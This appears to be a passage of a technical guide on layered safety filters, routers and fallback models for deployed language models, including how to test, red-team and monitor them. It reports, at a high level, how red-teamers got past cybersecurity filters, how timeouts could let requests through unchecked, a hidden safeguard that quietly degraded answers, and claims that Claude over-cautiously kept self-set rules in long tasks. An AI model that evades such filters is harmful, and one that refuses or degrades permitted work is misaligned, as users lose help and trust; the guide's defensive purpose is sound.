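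Applying the rule to every exchange would remove most of the compute savings from a cascade. Anthropic's production probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier and clears the rest itself. If the second classifier had to approve every exchange, compute use would rise about 18-fold, from 3.5% to roughly 64% of what Anthropic's old pair of classifiers used.

The operator can keep most of the savings by letting a cheap filter continue conversations with the abilities every user has, while requiring the expensive stage to approve any sensitive action or lift any safeguard. If 2% of requests need such approval and the filter escalates another 5.5%, the expensive stage handles at most 7.5% of traffic.

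This compromise is safe only if the remaining safeguards are good enough for requests that the first filter clears by mistake. The operator can test this by measuring the attack success rate with the second filter switched off, since a wrongly cleared request gets only the protection that remains. If the result is unacceptable for a subject such as nerve agents, everything on that subject should go to the second filter. Anthropic's probe reduces the risk somewhat because it keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes, so it can still escalate one that looked harmless at first.

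The operator also has to decide what happens when a check fails to run. A service fails open if it lets the request through and fails closed if it blocks it. Suppose a filter times out on 0.1% of 100,000 requests a day. If the service fails open, 100 requests go unchecked, and a user who can cause a timeout can get a harmful request through. If it fails closed, it turns away many people with ordinary questions. When there is a second filter, it is better to treat the failure as a flag and send the request to that filter, which can clear most of the 100. If the second filter also fails, the service should block the request.

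If the first filter goes down, this rule can overload the second. A second filter that normally receives 5.5% of traffic would receive all of it, about 18 times its usual load. Unless the operator has that much spare capacity, the second filter will fail too and the whole service will stop. Running a spare copy of the first filter is much cheaper than keeping that much extra capacity for the second.

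Cloud customers may have to write some of this behaviour themselves. Microsoft advises developers to check that the content filter's result contains no error object. This suggests that an answer can arrive even when the filter has failed to check it, so the developer's code has to withhold it. Azure customers can also set a model's filter to label harmful text without blocking it, and their software then has to act on the label.

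For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to review each proposed tool call before it runs. It recommends denying unauthorised actions, pausing ambiguous ones for human approval and blocking any action that can't be reviewed. It also recommends independent limits on the agent's access to files and networks, which still apply if the reviewer makes a mistake.

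Most operators should begin with the final check and a rule for failed checks, because these also protect paths that nobody thought to list. A shared policy makes the filters easier to maintain. Exact speculative decoding is worth adding when the operator already pays for a large model to answer every request and wants faster responses.

| Design | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
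|---|---|---|---|
| One check after the last model | The same filter reads every answer before the user does | A filter run on every answer, and some delay | Direct calls bypass it, or the filter misses a kind of harm |
| One written policy for all stages | Training data and tests start from the same rules | New data and retraining after each change | Classifiers generalise differently, and all stages share the policy's omissions |
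| Exact speculative decoding | Answers have the same probabilities as the large model's own | More arithmetic, and access to both models' probabilities | The large model's own faults remain, and software may not match the proof |
| Relaxed speculative decoding | At most a limit on each token's probability | Little extra computation | Attacks succeed more often while ordinary test scores barely change |
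| Cheap stages can't grant permissions, and failed checks count as flags | A cheap stage's error or outage can't authorise a sensitive action | More work for the expensive stage, and spare capacity | Wrongly cleared requests still get ordinary service, and an outage can stop everything |

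## Testing the assembled pipeline

A pipeline can break its safety property even if every filter and model in it has passed its own tests, so the operator has to test the whole pipeline as well as its parts. Testing the parts first saves work, because engineers can quickly trace a fault in a single stage, while a red team's successful attack on the whole service may take days to explain.

| Step | What the testers run | Faults that first appear here |
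|---|---|---|
| 1. Each stage alone | Every filter, router and answering model by itself | A weak filter, a model that helps too readily, a router no better than one fixed model |
| 2. Each path in turn | The whole pipeline, with every choice, flag, timeout and outage forced | A missing check, a lost system prompt, bad behaviour in a conversation another model began |
| 3. The deployed configuration | The service as users get it, with nothing forced | Unexpected traffic shares, a fallback that behaves worse than the model it replaces |
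| 4. Red-teaming | The same service, against people and programs that adapt | Requests steered to the weakest path, successes after many attempts |

### Each stage alone

Testers measure each filter's recall and false positive rate on labelled cases. They also test each answering model with the filters off, because when the filters miss a harmful request, only the model's own training can stop it from complying. A lot can depend on the filters. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but only Fable 5 has the full public safeguards.

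Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives cybersecurity results for Mythos 5 with all safeguards off. In one test, the model received crashes from Firefox 147, whose flaws Mozilla has since fixed, and had to write a working exploit. It succeeded in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%). Opus 4.8, which answers cybersecurity requests flagged in Fable 5, succeeded in 8.8%. By September, Anthropic had measured 98.0% for Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 also falls back to Opus 4.8, so the difference in capability between the filtered model and its fallback is slightly larger.

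A router needs its own test too, and the result depends heavily on what the testers compare it with.

### Comparing a router with one fixed model

A router that chooses models for safety should produce fewer harmful answers than the safest single model in its pool. Some benchmarks use the test results to identify that model. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina argue that this can make a router look worse than it is. They used results from HELM Safety, a public benchmark, for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two judge models rated it harmful.

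As noted earlier, choosing the safest model with hindsight lowered the rate of harmful answers by 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points under random splits and by 4.5 to 11.3 points with whole categories held out. Routers don't have that hindsight, because developers tune them without seeing the test requests.

Under random splits, the advantage of choosing a model in hindsight is mostly luck, since some model in a large pool will do well on a small test by chance. When the test contains new categories, choosing in hindsight also means knowing which model handles them best. If model A gives harmful answers to 2% of weapons questions and 30% of requests for copyrighted text, while model B gives them to 10% of both, an operator who can test only on weapons questions picks A. Someone who knows that the remaining requests concern copyright picks B, whose rate of harmful answers on those requests is 20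 percentage points lower.

The table shows the average share of harmful answers with whole categories held out.

| Models in the pool | Safest model chosen with hindsight | Safest model chosen on the other categories | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router looks worse than a single model in the hindsight comparison and slightly better in the fair one. Even the fair comparison flatters it somewhat, because the median difference is zero and the average gain comes almost entirely from settling on a better single model. The way the router scores models explains this. For each request, it gives every model the score

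s = λ · p + (1 − λ) · m

where p is the predicted chance that the model answers this request harmfully and m is the average of those predictions over all requests. The model with the lowest score answers. Suppose model A has p = 0.05 and m = 0.20, and model B has p = 0.10 and m = 0.12. With λ at 1, A wins by 0.05 to 0.10. With λ at 0.2, B wins by 0.116 to 0.17. With λ at 0, the router ignores the request and always uses B.

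When Bhatti and Vaddina held out whole categories, tuning set λ to 0 in almost every case. In 82% to 91% of comparisons, the router sent every request to the one model an operator would have chosen without a router. Under random splits, it used several models and on average beat even the model chosen in hindsight. A safety router can therefore help when new requests resemble its training data, but handling unfamiliar requests is a large part of its purpose.

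One team did this work, analysing stored answers rather than a running service, and the effect sizes vary widely. Only three of seven safety datasets met a criterion the researchers had set in advance. In HELM Safety, 100 of the 393 requests concern copyright. Without them, the extra loss from holding out categories falls from 4.1 to 1.1 points for pools of two models. With all 44 models, the hindsight advantage is 11.3 points when either judge can mark an answer as harmful, but 1.2 points under one of the judges alone. On LLMRouterBench, another routing benchmark, choosing the best model with hindsight made no difference in the benchmark's own setting.

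An operator can follow the same procedure for another service but can't apply these figures to it. The operator first names the categories to hold out and chooses the fixed model on the remaining data, then runs the test and reports any hindsight comparison separately. The test should also count refusals of harmless requests, because the model with the least harm among the 44 refused them at 1.62 times the median rate.

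### Forcing each path

Ordinary traffic reaches some paths too rarely to test them. If 0.5% of requests go to a backup model, collecting 300 trials on that path takes about 60,000 requests. Operators can instead build test switches that force the router to pick a given model, a filter to flag a request or time out, or a model to appear to be down. The cleaning-products pipeline has eight paths if the service can't skip the output check, so 300 trials on each take 2,400 runs. Users must not be able to reach these switches, or they could turn off a filter by forcing a timeout.

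A few requests per path are enough to check that the pipeline's components are connected correctly. The logs should show that each filter ran and received the right text, and that the answering model had the operator's system prompt and settings. Measuring the violation rate takes many more requests. Using the same hostile requests on every path makes the rates comparable. Fallback models also need testing on requests that the filters have flagged.

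Some paths switch models in the middle of a conversation. Starting each model on an empty conversation doesn't test them.

### Why stored conversations misjudge a switch

An inexpensive way to test a switch from a large model to a small one is to take a stored conversation with the large model, replace its answers from some point on with the small model's recorded answers, and score the result. This assumes that the user would have sent the same messages after the switch. But if the small model asks which cleaning products the user has at home, the user will probably reply with a list, not with the next message in the log.

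Xue and colleagues therefore offer two kinds of test for routers. In the first, nine models have already answered every turn of 3,996 recorded conversations, and the software looks up the rating for whichever model the router picks. In the second, a simulated user reads the chosen model's reply and writes the next message or ends the conversation. The first test takes little compute and gives every router the same messages. Only the second lets a reply change what the user asks next, though its results depend on how realistic the simulated user is.

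Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured the error for agents that repair software bugs. The experiment used two small open models with about 4 and 14 billion parameters, and went as follows:

1. One model worked on a bug until it finished or ran out of steps, while the software logged every action.
2. Gonuguntla chose a point 30% or 70% of the way through and repeated the logged actions up to there in a fresh copy of the environment.
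3. The other model received the history so far and continued live.
4. As a control, the original model also continued live from the same point.

The control is necessary because models can give different outputs for the same input, even at temperature 0. The smaller model's control runs differed from the log at least 90% of the time, and the larger model's differed about half the time.

After an early switch, the new model's first action differed from the log in about three quarters of runs. In the controls, this happened in 35% of runs with the smaller model and 6% with the larger. On average, 3% to 8% of the logged steps were still valid after an early switch, and 34% to 39% after a late one. A replay would have scored the remaining steps in situations that never arose.

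In five runs, switching also changed whether the agent repaired the bug, while none of the 359 control runs changed the outcome. Gonuguntla then used the logs to predict the outcome of each switch. The predictions missed all three successes that followed a switch and forecast two successes that didn't happen.

These cases are few because the models repaired at most 3% of the bugs on their own. The study also used only one type of agent and didn't measure safety. But the finding that logged steps stop being valid doesn't depend on the success rate. To test a fallback in the middle of a conversation, an operator should continue the conversation live with the new model and run the original model from the same point as a control. Nobody seems to have published such a test under attack, and Bhatti and Vaddina found no evaluation of mid-run switching against an attacker when they looked for one.

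### The deployed configuration

In the third step, testers use the service the way customers do, with the real system prompt and filters and no forced choices. Leaving out the system prompt can change how much safer one model looks than another. In September, Anthropic tested single harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%. With the prompt from Anthropic's own app, the figures were 99.53% and 99.54%. Someone who tested only without the prompt would have concluded that Fable 5.1 was a step back, though the app's users would hardly have noticed a difference. A developer who calls Fable 5.1 without a similar prompt would still get the lower figure.

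Testing the assembled pipeline also shows how much traffic each path carries, which depends on who is using the service. Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback, but when an automated investigator tried to get the model to cooperate with misuse, more than half of the conversations fell back to Opus 4.8. A safety test that sends hostile requests to Fable 5 is therefore partly a test of Opus 4.8.

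Anthropic says that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 perform almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. It infers this from the filters, which fired consistently in all its cybersecurity tests, and publishes no separate scores for either Fable model. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. A fallback model would therefore have continued from whatever the stronger model had done by then.

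Anthropic also ran cybersecurity tests with Fable 5 set to block flagged requests instead of falling back, and reports that the model made no progress. This suggests that the work done before a flag achieves little by itself, but the tests didn't measure whether that work would help Opus 4.8 after a fallback. Measuring that would require comparing Fable 5 with fallback on to Opus 4.8 alone. Anthropic's conclusion about the assembled pipeline is therefore a plausible inference, not a measured result.

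Anthropic ran a wider behavioural audit on the whole system in September, in which a language model played users and tools, tried to draw out bad behaviour, and scored the results. The audit included about 720 investigations per model, with all filters and fallbacks on. The fallbacks caused minor regressions on several measures. The fallback models were less aligned than Fable 5.1, so conversations went slightly worse after a switch. Testing one stage alone could not have shown this, because the filter was right to flag the request and the fallback model behaved as it normally does.

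Whether this counts as a failure depends on the safety property. Anthropic points out that the replacement models can give less serious help, which is acceptable under a capability ceiling. An operator who has promised to ban the content would have to fix it.

### Recording which model answered

Testers can't interpret any of these results without knowing which model wrote each answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, software for running evaluations. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains how Inspect handles Claude models whose filters can pass a request to another model. For each answer, Inspect records the model the tester requested, the model that answered and the number of requests the fallback model served. It also adds up the fallbacks in each test case, including those by sub-agents and by the models that grade the answers.

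The log includes later turns that go straight to the fallback model without a new refusal. If a filter flags the third of 20 user messages and the conversation stays on the fallback model, that model gives 18 answers after a single refusal, so counting only refusals would miss 17 of them.

Suppose an evaluator runs Fable 5 on 200 hacking tasks with no fallback configured. The filter stops 150, and the model solves 30 of the other 50. By default, Inspect treats a refusal as ordinary output and usually scores it zero, like a failed attempt. The model therefore scores 15%, although it solved 60% of the tasks it was allowed to finish. An evaluator who takes 15% as a measure of ability would greatly underestimate the model.

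With fallback on, Opus 4.8 might solve 20 of the 150 flagged tasks, which raises the total to 50 of 200, or 25%. That figure is right for the deployed service but not for either model. It will also change if the operator replaces the fallback model, even though the test is still labeled "Fable 5".

Testers can set Inspect to raise an error when a model refuses, so that nobody mistakes the refusal for a wrong answer. By default, the first error stops the whole evaluation, so testers have to change a second setting to keep it running. If they apply the refusal setting generally, it also covers the grading model, which may refuse to read a harmful answer.

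Inspect ignores the fallback setting, with a warning, when testers reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or through Anthropic's batch mode. A test run there could end in refusals where users of Anthropic's own API would get an answer from Opus 4.8. When a fallback model answers, the API doesn't report which category triggered the flag, so testers who need separate counts for biology and cybersecurity have to rerun the requests with fallback off.

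### What zero failures can show

The earlier rule for single models, a limit of about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure, also applies to a whole pipeline. It comes from the probability of seeing no failure if the true rate is p, which is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. With no failures in 3,000 trials, testers can claim a failure rate below 0.1%. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials with no failures.

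One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. An operator who repairs the pipeline after a failure has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

The limit applies to each path separately. If 5% of 3,000 end-to-end trials take the fallback path, only 150 trials test that path, and its limit is 2%. An operator who wants a limit of 0.1% on every path has to force 3,000 trials through each one.

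Trials that resemble each other provide less evidence. Suppose the 3,000 trials consist of 30 requests, each in 100 different wordings. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

where k is the number of wordings per request and ρ measures how strongly their results agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 3,000 trials count as about 275 and the limit rises to about 1.1%.

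The grader can also miss violations. If it misses 20% of them, the limit becomes 3/(0.8 × 3,000), or 0.125%. Testers can estimate the share it misses by giving it answers that experts have marked as violations.

The limit covers only the average rate over requests like those in the test, so it doesn't apply to an adaptive attacker, who chooses requests, learns from each refusal and can reuse whatever works. If one wording in a million gets a prohibited answer, 3,000 random trials will almost certainly miss it, but a person who finds it can succeed every time, as can anyone they share it with.

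### Red-teaming the whole service

The last step is to measure how much effort it takes to break the safety property. Anthropic arranged several such tests of Fable 5's and Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts | Two successes, each on a single task |
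| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 200 questions | Useful information on two |

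The 3/n rule doesn't apply here, because real attackers are not a random sample of the people in the private bounty. With 2,000 submissions and no success, the rule would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.15%. Yet UK AISI's red-teamers, who were not a random sample of those people either, found a way past the filters within hours. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because bounty participants had to complete whole tasks, while UK AISI first obtained answers to single questions.

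Red-teamers' access matters as much as their skill. Bounty participants couldn't use the API, which ruled out heavily automated attacks, and couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's automated attacker could go back in this way, and it completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 with their default filters. Anthropic doesn't regard the 5% as a significant weakness because it says some of these tasks are simple and have legitimate uses. An operator should still give red-teamers at least the access that a paying customer has, including retries, automation and any setting that can change a request's path through the pipeline.

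Another limit of the public bounty is that participants attacked Opus 4.8, protected by filters like Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself. Both systems used the same classifier but different probes, so a request that one probe catches might get past the other. The 100,000 attempts are therefore weaker evidence about Fable 5 than the same number of attempts on Fable 5 itself would be.

The effort needed to break a pipeline is a more useful test result than the percentage of attacks that succeed. Anthropic expects its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, though not to be perfect. An operator can set a similar target, then record how many hours testers took to first succeed, what access they had, and how many different tasks the same approach worked on. UK AISI warns against using the times it recorded to compare Fable 5 with other systems, because it had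 to adapt its methods to long agent tasks during a short test.

Red-teamers may also use models outside the pipeline. Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four sessions with Fable 5.1, but a less capable second model supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects such models to do about as well without Fable 5.1, which would mean that the ceiling held. Testers can check this by giving the second model the same tasks and the same amount of expert help, but no access to Fable 5.1.

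## Keeping the property while the system runs and changes

Test results describe the pipeline as it was during the test. After that, suppliers retrain filters, operators edit system prompts, and users ask new kinds of questions. Operators therefore need records that show whether the safety property still holds, and a rule for when to test again.

### What to record for each request

A useful log entry contains:

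- the model the software requested and the exact version of the model that answered
- the path, including every filter that ran or timed out and every model that declined
- each filter's score, threshold and version, for requests that passed as well as those it flagged
- the versions of the written policy, the system prompt and the routing rules
- the access route, such as the supplier's own API or a cloud platform.

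A filter's scores help explain why it missed a harmful request. If the threshold was 0.5, a score of 0.49 suggests lowering the threshold, while a score of 0.02 suggests the filter needs new training data. Customers of a closed service may not see these scores. For example, when a filter declines a request, Claude's API returns a category and an explanation, but no score.

The most important thing to record about each answer is which model wrote it. Suppose an operator grades 10,000 answers a week, all requested from Fable 5. Fable 5 writes 9,600 of them, with 10 violations, and the fallback model writes 400, with 2. A change to the system prompt then raises the fallback model's violations to 8. The total rises from 12 to 18, and a week that bad would occur by chance about one time in 16, so the operator might ignore it. The fallback model's rise alone would occur by chance about one time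 in 900, but an operator who didn't record which model answered can't see that rise separately.

According to Anthropic, Claude's API shows which model answered in several places. The "model" field contains the name of the model that produced the returned answer. A "fallback" block marks where one model took over from another and gives the category of the flag. The "usage.iterations" list has an entry for every attempt, labeled "message" for the requested model and "fallback_message" for the fallback model that produced the final response. That response can still be a refusal, so developers also have to check the "stop_reason" field.

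Developers can still record the wrong model. If a filter stops Fable 5 partway through a streamed answer and Opus 4.8 finishes it, the stream's opening message will already have listed Fable 5 as the model. A developer who logs the name from that message will attribute the whole answer to Fable 5.

Anthropic advises developers to count refusals and answers from fallback models, and to set an alert on the gap between the two. Suppose Fable 5 declines 500 requests in a day. Opus 4.8 answers 420 of them, but a background program without the fallback setting leaves the other 80 unanswered, so the gap should be 80. That day, users also send 80 follow-up messages in conversations that have already fallen back. The API passes these straight to Opus 4.8, and the answers count as fallback answers, so the total reaches 500 and no alert goes off. Developers can count the follow-ups separately because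 they have a "fallback_message" entry but no entry for Fable 5.

Keeping detailed records reduces users' privacy. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic stores Fable 5 prompts and answers for up to 30 days to run its safety classifiers, and for up to two years after a flagged violation. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model for this reason. An operator can delete the prompts and answers early and keep the scores, versions and model names for longer.

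### How access routes differ

The same Claude model can respond to a flag differently depending on how the developer reaches it.

| Access route | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|
| Claude API, or the Claude service that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud | The API can retry on a fallback model if the developer enables this |
| Other cloud platforms | The developer's software has to retry |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 on any platform | The developer's software has to retry |
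| Batches of requests on any platform | The developer has to find the refusals and submit them again |

According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the permitted fallbacks for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 are Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 may fall back only to Opus 4.8, and Sonnet 5.5 only to Sonnet 5. A developer who writes the retry code can get a refund for the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model, but only if that model is on the list and the retry comes within five minutes of the refusal. A developer who gives up the refund can send the request to any model, including another company's, so the capability ceiling then depends on the developer.

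Developers can read the list automatically on the Claude API and on Anthropic's own platform on AWS. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry don't provide it, so developers there have to copy it from the documentation and watch for changes.

Some routes may also return a conversation to the stronger model sooner. Unlike the Claude API, Anthropic's software library keeps a conversation on the fallback model only if the developer shares a small record between the conversation's requests. Without that record, the next message goes to Fable 5 first, giving a persistent user another chance to pass its filter.

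Refusals are easiest to miss in batches, which developers use for large jobs that can wait. If a batch request includes the fallback setting, it fails with an error. Without the setting, a refused request comes back as "succeeded", and the developer has to read its "stop_reason" to find the refusal. Suppose a clinic has Claude summarise 10,000 records overnight and a filter flags 3% of them. A progress page that counts successes will show 10,000, although 300 records have no summary.

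Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms of refusal. A filter's refusal has the "stop_reason" value described earlier, a failed check on the input or on copyright produces an error, and the model's own refusal is ordinary text. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can end with the same "end_turn" value as a completed one, so developers have to check a second field to tell them apart.

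Safeguards also differ between OpenAI's API and Codex, so testing one route doesn't cover the others. An operator should trigger a flag on every route in use and check which model answers, what the user sees and what the log contains.

### Half of 500 health questions

Operators need to limit false alarms as well as missed harm, and an overall average can hide a very high false-alarm rate in one subject. At launch, Anthropic put Fable 5's fallback rate at fewer than 5% of sessions, but *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found a far higher rate for health questions.

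The study used the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from HealthSearchQA, a public collection of 3,173 health questions that people ask search engines. Each question was entered once into Fable 5, in a new conversation, between 9 and 12 June 2026. Two reviewers recorded whether a fallback notice appeared before the answer. They agreed on 474 of the 500, and a third reviewer decided the other 26.

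Fable 5's filter sent 243 questions (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 began answering another 21, but a safety interruption cut off each answer. Fable 5 fully answered only 236 questions (47.2%).

| Type of question | Sent to the fallback model |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 32 of 36 (88.9%) |
| Reproduction and pregnancy | 23 of 29 (79.3%) |
| Infectious disease | 34 of 50 (68.0%) |
| Mental and behavioural health | 5 of 19 (26.3%) |
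| Prognosis or severity, all subjects | 101 of 160 (63.1%) |
| Diagnosis or treatment, all subjects | 1 of 55 (1.8%) |

The filter flagged "Can low blood pressure cause blue lips?" but not the same question about high blood pressure. It also flagged all ten questions with the word "spread" and 27 of the 30 with "cancer". This suggests vocabulary mattered a great deal, but questions about treatment tend to contain fewer disease names, so the study can't separate the effect of wording from that of subject.

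Adiniaev and colleagues gave the same questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, which declined to answer 95 of them. Fable 5's filter flagged 243, but only 25 questions were in both sets. If the two sets were unrelated, the overlap would be about 46, so the two companies' safeguards seem to react to different things.

The alphabetical sample contained too many questions about prognosis, but adjusting for this barely changed the overall rate. It matters more that nobody independently checked that all 500 questions were harmless, and that the researchers didn't record Opus 4.8's answers. Many of the 243 users it answered may have received a perfectly good reply. The 21 interruptions are more worrying, because a medical answer that stops halfway may lack the warning that should follow.

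The result is consistent with Anthropic's figure, which covers sessions on all subjects. If 4% of sessions contained one health question of this kind, fallbacks on those questions would affect 1.9% of sessions (0.04 × 48.6%). An operator should therefore set a limit on fallbacks for each subject that matters to its users. A 2% limit for ordinary health questions would allow at most 10 of the 500 to fall back.

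False alarms can also lead users to leave. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, says in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Some of their requests may go to models with weaker filters.

### What the August update left out

In August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter with the one trained on a rewritten constitution, and measured an 85% reduction in biology fallbacks across its own products. If the same reduction applied to the health questions, their fallback rate would have fallen from 48.6% to about 7%. This estimate is rough because Anthropic didn't measure the reduction on those questions. Adiniaev and colleagues suggest repeating their questions on a later version of Fable 5, which would measure the change directly.

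Anthropic published much less about the harmful requests that the new filter misses. In its announcement, it says it verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't include recall for either the old or the new filter, the number of test cases or any red-teaming results.

The 85% drop in flags can't replace those figures. Suppose the old filter flagged 10,000 harmless requests and 95 of 100 harmful ones, and the new filter flags 1,450 harmless requests. If the new filter still catches 95 harmful requests, total flags fall from 10,095 to 1,545, or by about 85%. If it catches only 60, total flags fall to 1,510, which is also a drop of about 85%. Harmful requests are so rare that an increase from 5 misses to 40 barely changes the total.

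Because Anthropic retrained the filter instead of just raising a threshold, the new filter may well be better at telling medicine from weapons research, but a reader can't confirm this from the announcement. An operator who makes a similar change should run the old and new filters on the same harmful cases and report recall for each category alongside the reduction in false alarms.

### A safeguard that users couldn't see

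With a visible fallback, users at least know they are no longer getting the model they chose. Fable 5 launched without any notice for one subject, work on frontier language models. When its safeguards detected such work, they made Fable 5 less effective at it while it continued to answer.

Anthropic described the measure in the system card, which is more than 300 pages long. The blogger thezvi quotes the card at length in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The measure's methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's activations. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly says that the documentation didn't disclose the restriction, but users did receive no notice when it applied to them.

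Serving records would not have revealed the problem either. Fable 5 wrote the answers, so the "model" field would have been correct, and there would have been no refusal or fallback to log. Random quality checks would probably have missed it too, because at 0.03% of traffic, a sample of 1,000 requests has only a 26% chance of containing at least one affected answer. A customer could have found the problem only by repeatedly testing the model on the restricted subject.

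Anthropic had two main reasons for the measure. It told Fortune (2026) that enforcing its terms through safeguards avoided helping the actors most willing to break them. It also cited national security and foreign adversaries, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*. Anthropic hid the measure because a hidden safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner. Users can probe a visible one and learn what triggers it, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time and causes more false alarms.

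Critics objected to both the secrecy and the restriction. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade research help without telling the user. Researchers also complained that they had paid for worse answers than they expected. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, argued in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that the company with the best model should itself stop using it for frontier AI, while everyone else keeps access. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals entirely.

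thezvi accepts the restriction but not the secrecy. If a hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but makes people doubt 3% of them, he argues, it does more damage than a visible fallback on 0.3%.

Within two days, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. It warned that the visible version would cause more false alarms while the company improved the classifiers.

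The suspicion lasted much longer, and in November 2026 users again accused Claude of sabotaging long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic ante quejas* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied this. He blamed excessive caution, saying that Claude keeps following rules it set itself earlier in a long task. Anthropic had seen the same behaviour in its internal work. Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude* adds that Anthropic limits the AI research ability of a newer model, Fable 5.2, but says it no longer degrades answers while the model is running. Drew Breunig, who founded a software company, points out that Claude's apologies are weak evidence of sabotage, because chatbots apologise even when they were right.

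For most operators, disclosure is the better choice, since customers can't verify a service that changes without any sign. The notice doesn't have to reveal much to attackers. Claude's API returns the category but not the score or threshold, so users know that a safeguard acted but learn less about how close they came to passing it.

### Changes that call for new tests

An operator can prepare a list of changes in advance, with the tests that each one requires.

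| Change | What earlier tests no longer establish | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| New version of an answering model | Its violation rate, and the accuracy of any probe on its activations | Hostile requests on every path to the model, and a new test of the probe, with retraining if needed |
| New model in the eligible pool | The worst rate a user can reach, the capability ceiling and the traffic shares | The full admission test, a comparison with the reference model, and a new test of the router |
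| New or retrained filter | Recall, false alarms and the mix of cases that later stages receive | Old and new filter on the same cases, then the whole cascade and red-teaming |
| Moved threshold | Recall, false alarms and the load on later stages | A recalculation from stored scores, then later stages on the cases they newly receive |
| Changed system prompt | Every answering model's violation rate | Hostile and ordinary requests to each model with the new prompt |
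| New fallback model | The ceiling, and behaviour after a flag | Flagged requests, and live continuations of conversations |
| Changed written policy | The labels on the test cases | New labels, then the tests for a new filter |
| New access route or gateway version | How the software handles refusals and errors | A forced flag, timeout and outage |

Running two filters on the same cases makes small losses easier to detect. Suppose the old filter misses 50 of 1,000 harmful cases and the new one misses 59. If each filter were tested on a separate sample, two equally good filters would show a gap at least this large in the same direction nearly 20% of the time. If both were tested on the same 1,000 cases, the operator could see that the new filter misses 12 cases the old one caught and catches 3 the old one missed. Two equally good filters would produce a split of at least 12 to 3 against the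 new one only about 2% of the time.

Moving the threshold also changes how many requests the fallback model receives. If the share of flagged requests rises from 1% to 2%, that number doubles. Anthropic advises developers to account for this when setting the fallback model's rate limits.

Changing the fallback model can break requests that worked before. If a developer names a fallback model that lacks a feature the request uses, Claude's API normally rejects the request before any model runs. The new model may also receive less of the conversation than the old one. For example, Opus 4.8 can't read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 produced earlier in a conversation, so the API removes it.

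Some changes come from the supplier, and the operator may hear of them late or not at all. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June after a US government directive and restored it on 1 July with an extra classifier, trained after a reported bypass of the cybersecurity safeguards. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often. Adiniaev and colleagues recommend auditing after each such event and reporting fallback rates alongside answer quality.

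To detect unannounced changes, an operator can send the same 200 harmless questions on sensitive subjects through every access route each day. Harmless questions are safer because hostile ones could lead the supplier to restrict the account. If about 10 normally fall back and one day 60 do, the supplier has probably changed a filter or threshold. The operator should also investigate if the number drops from 10 to none, because the filter may have improved or stopped running. The operator can find out which by rerunning the stored harmful cases in an account the supplier has approved for such tests.
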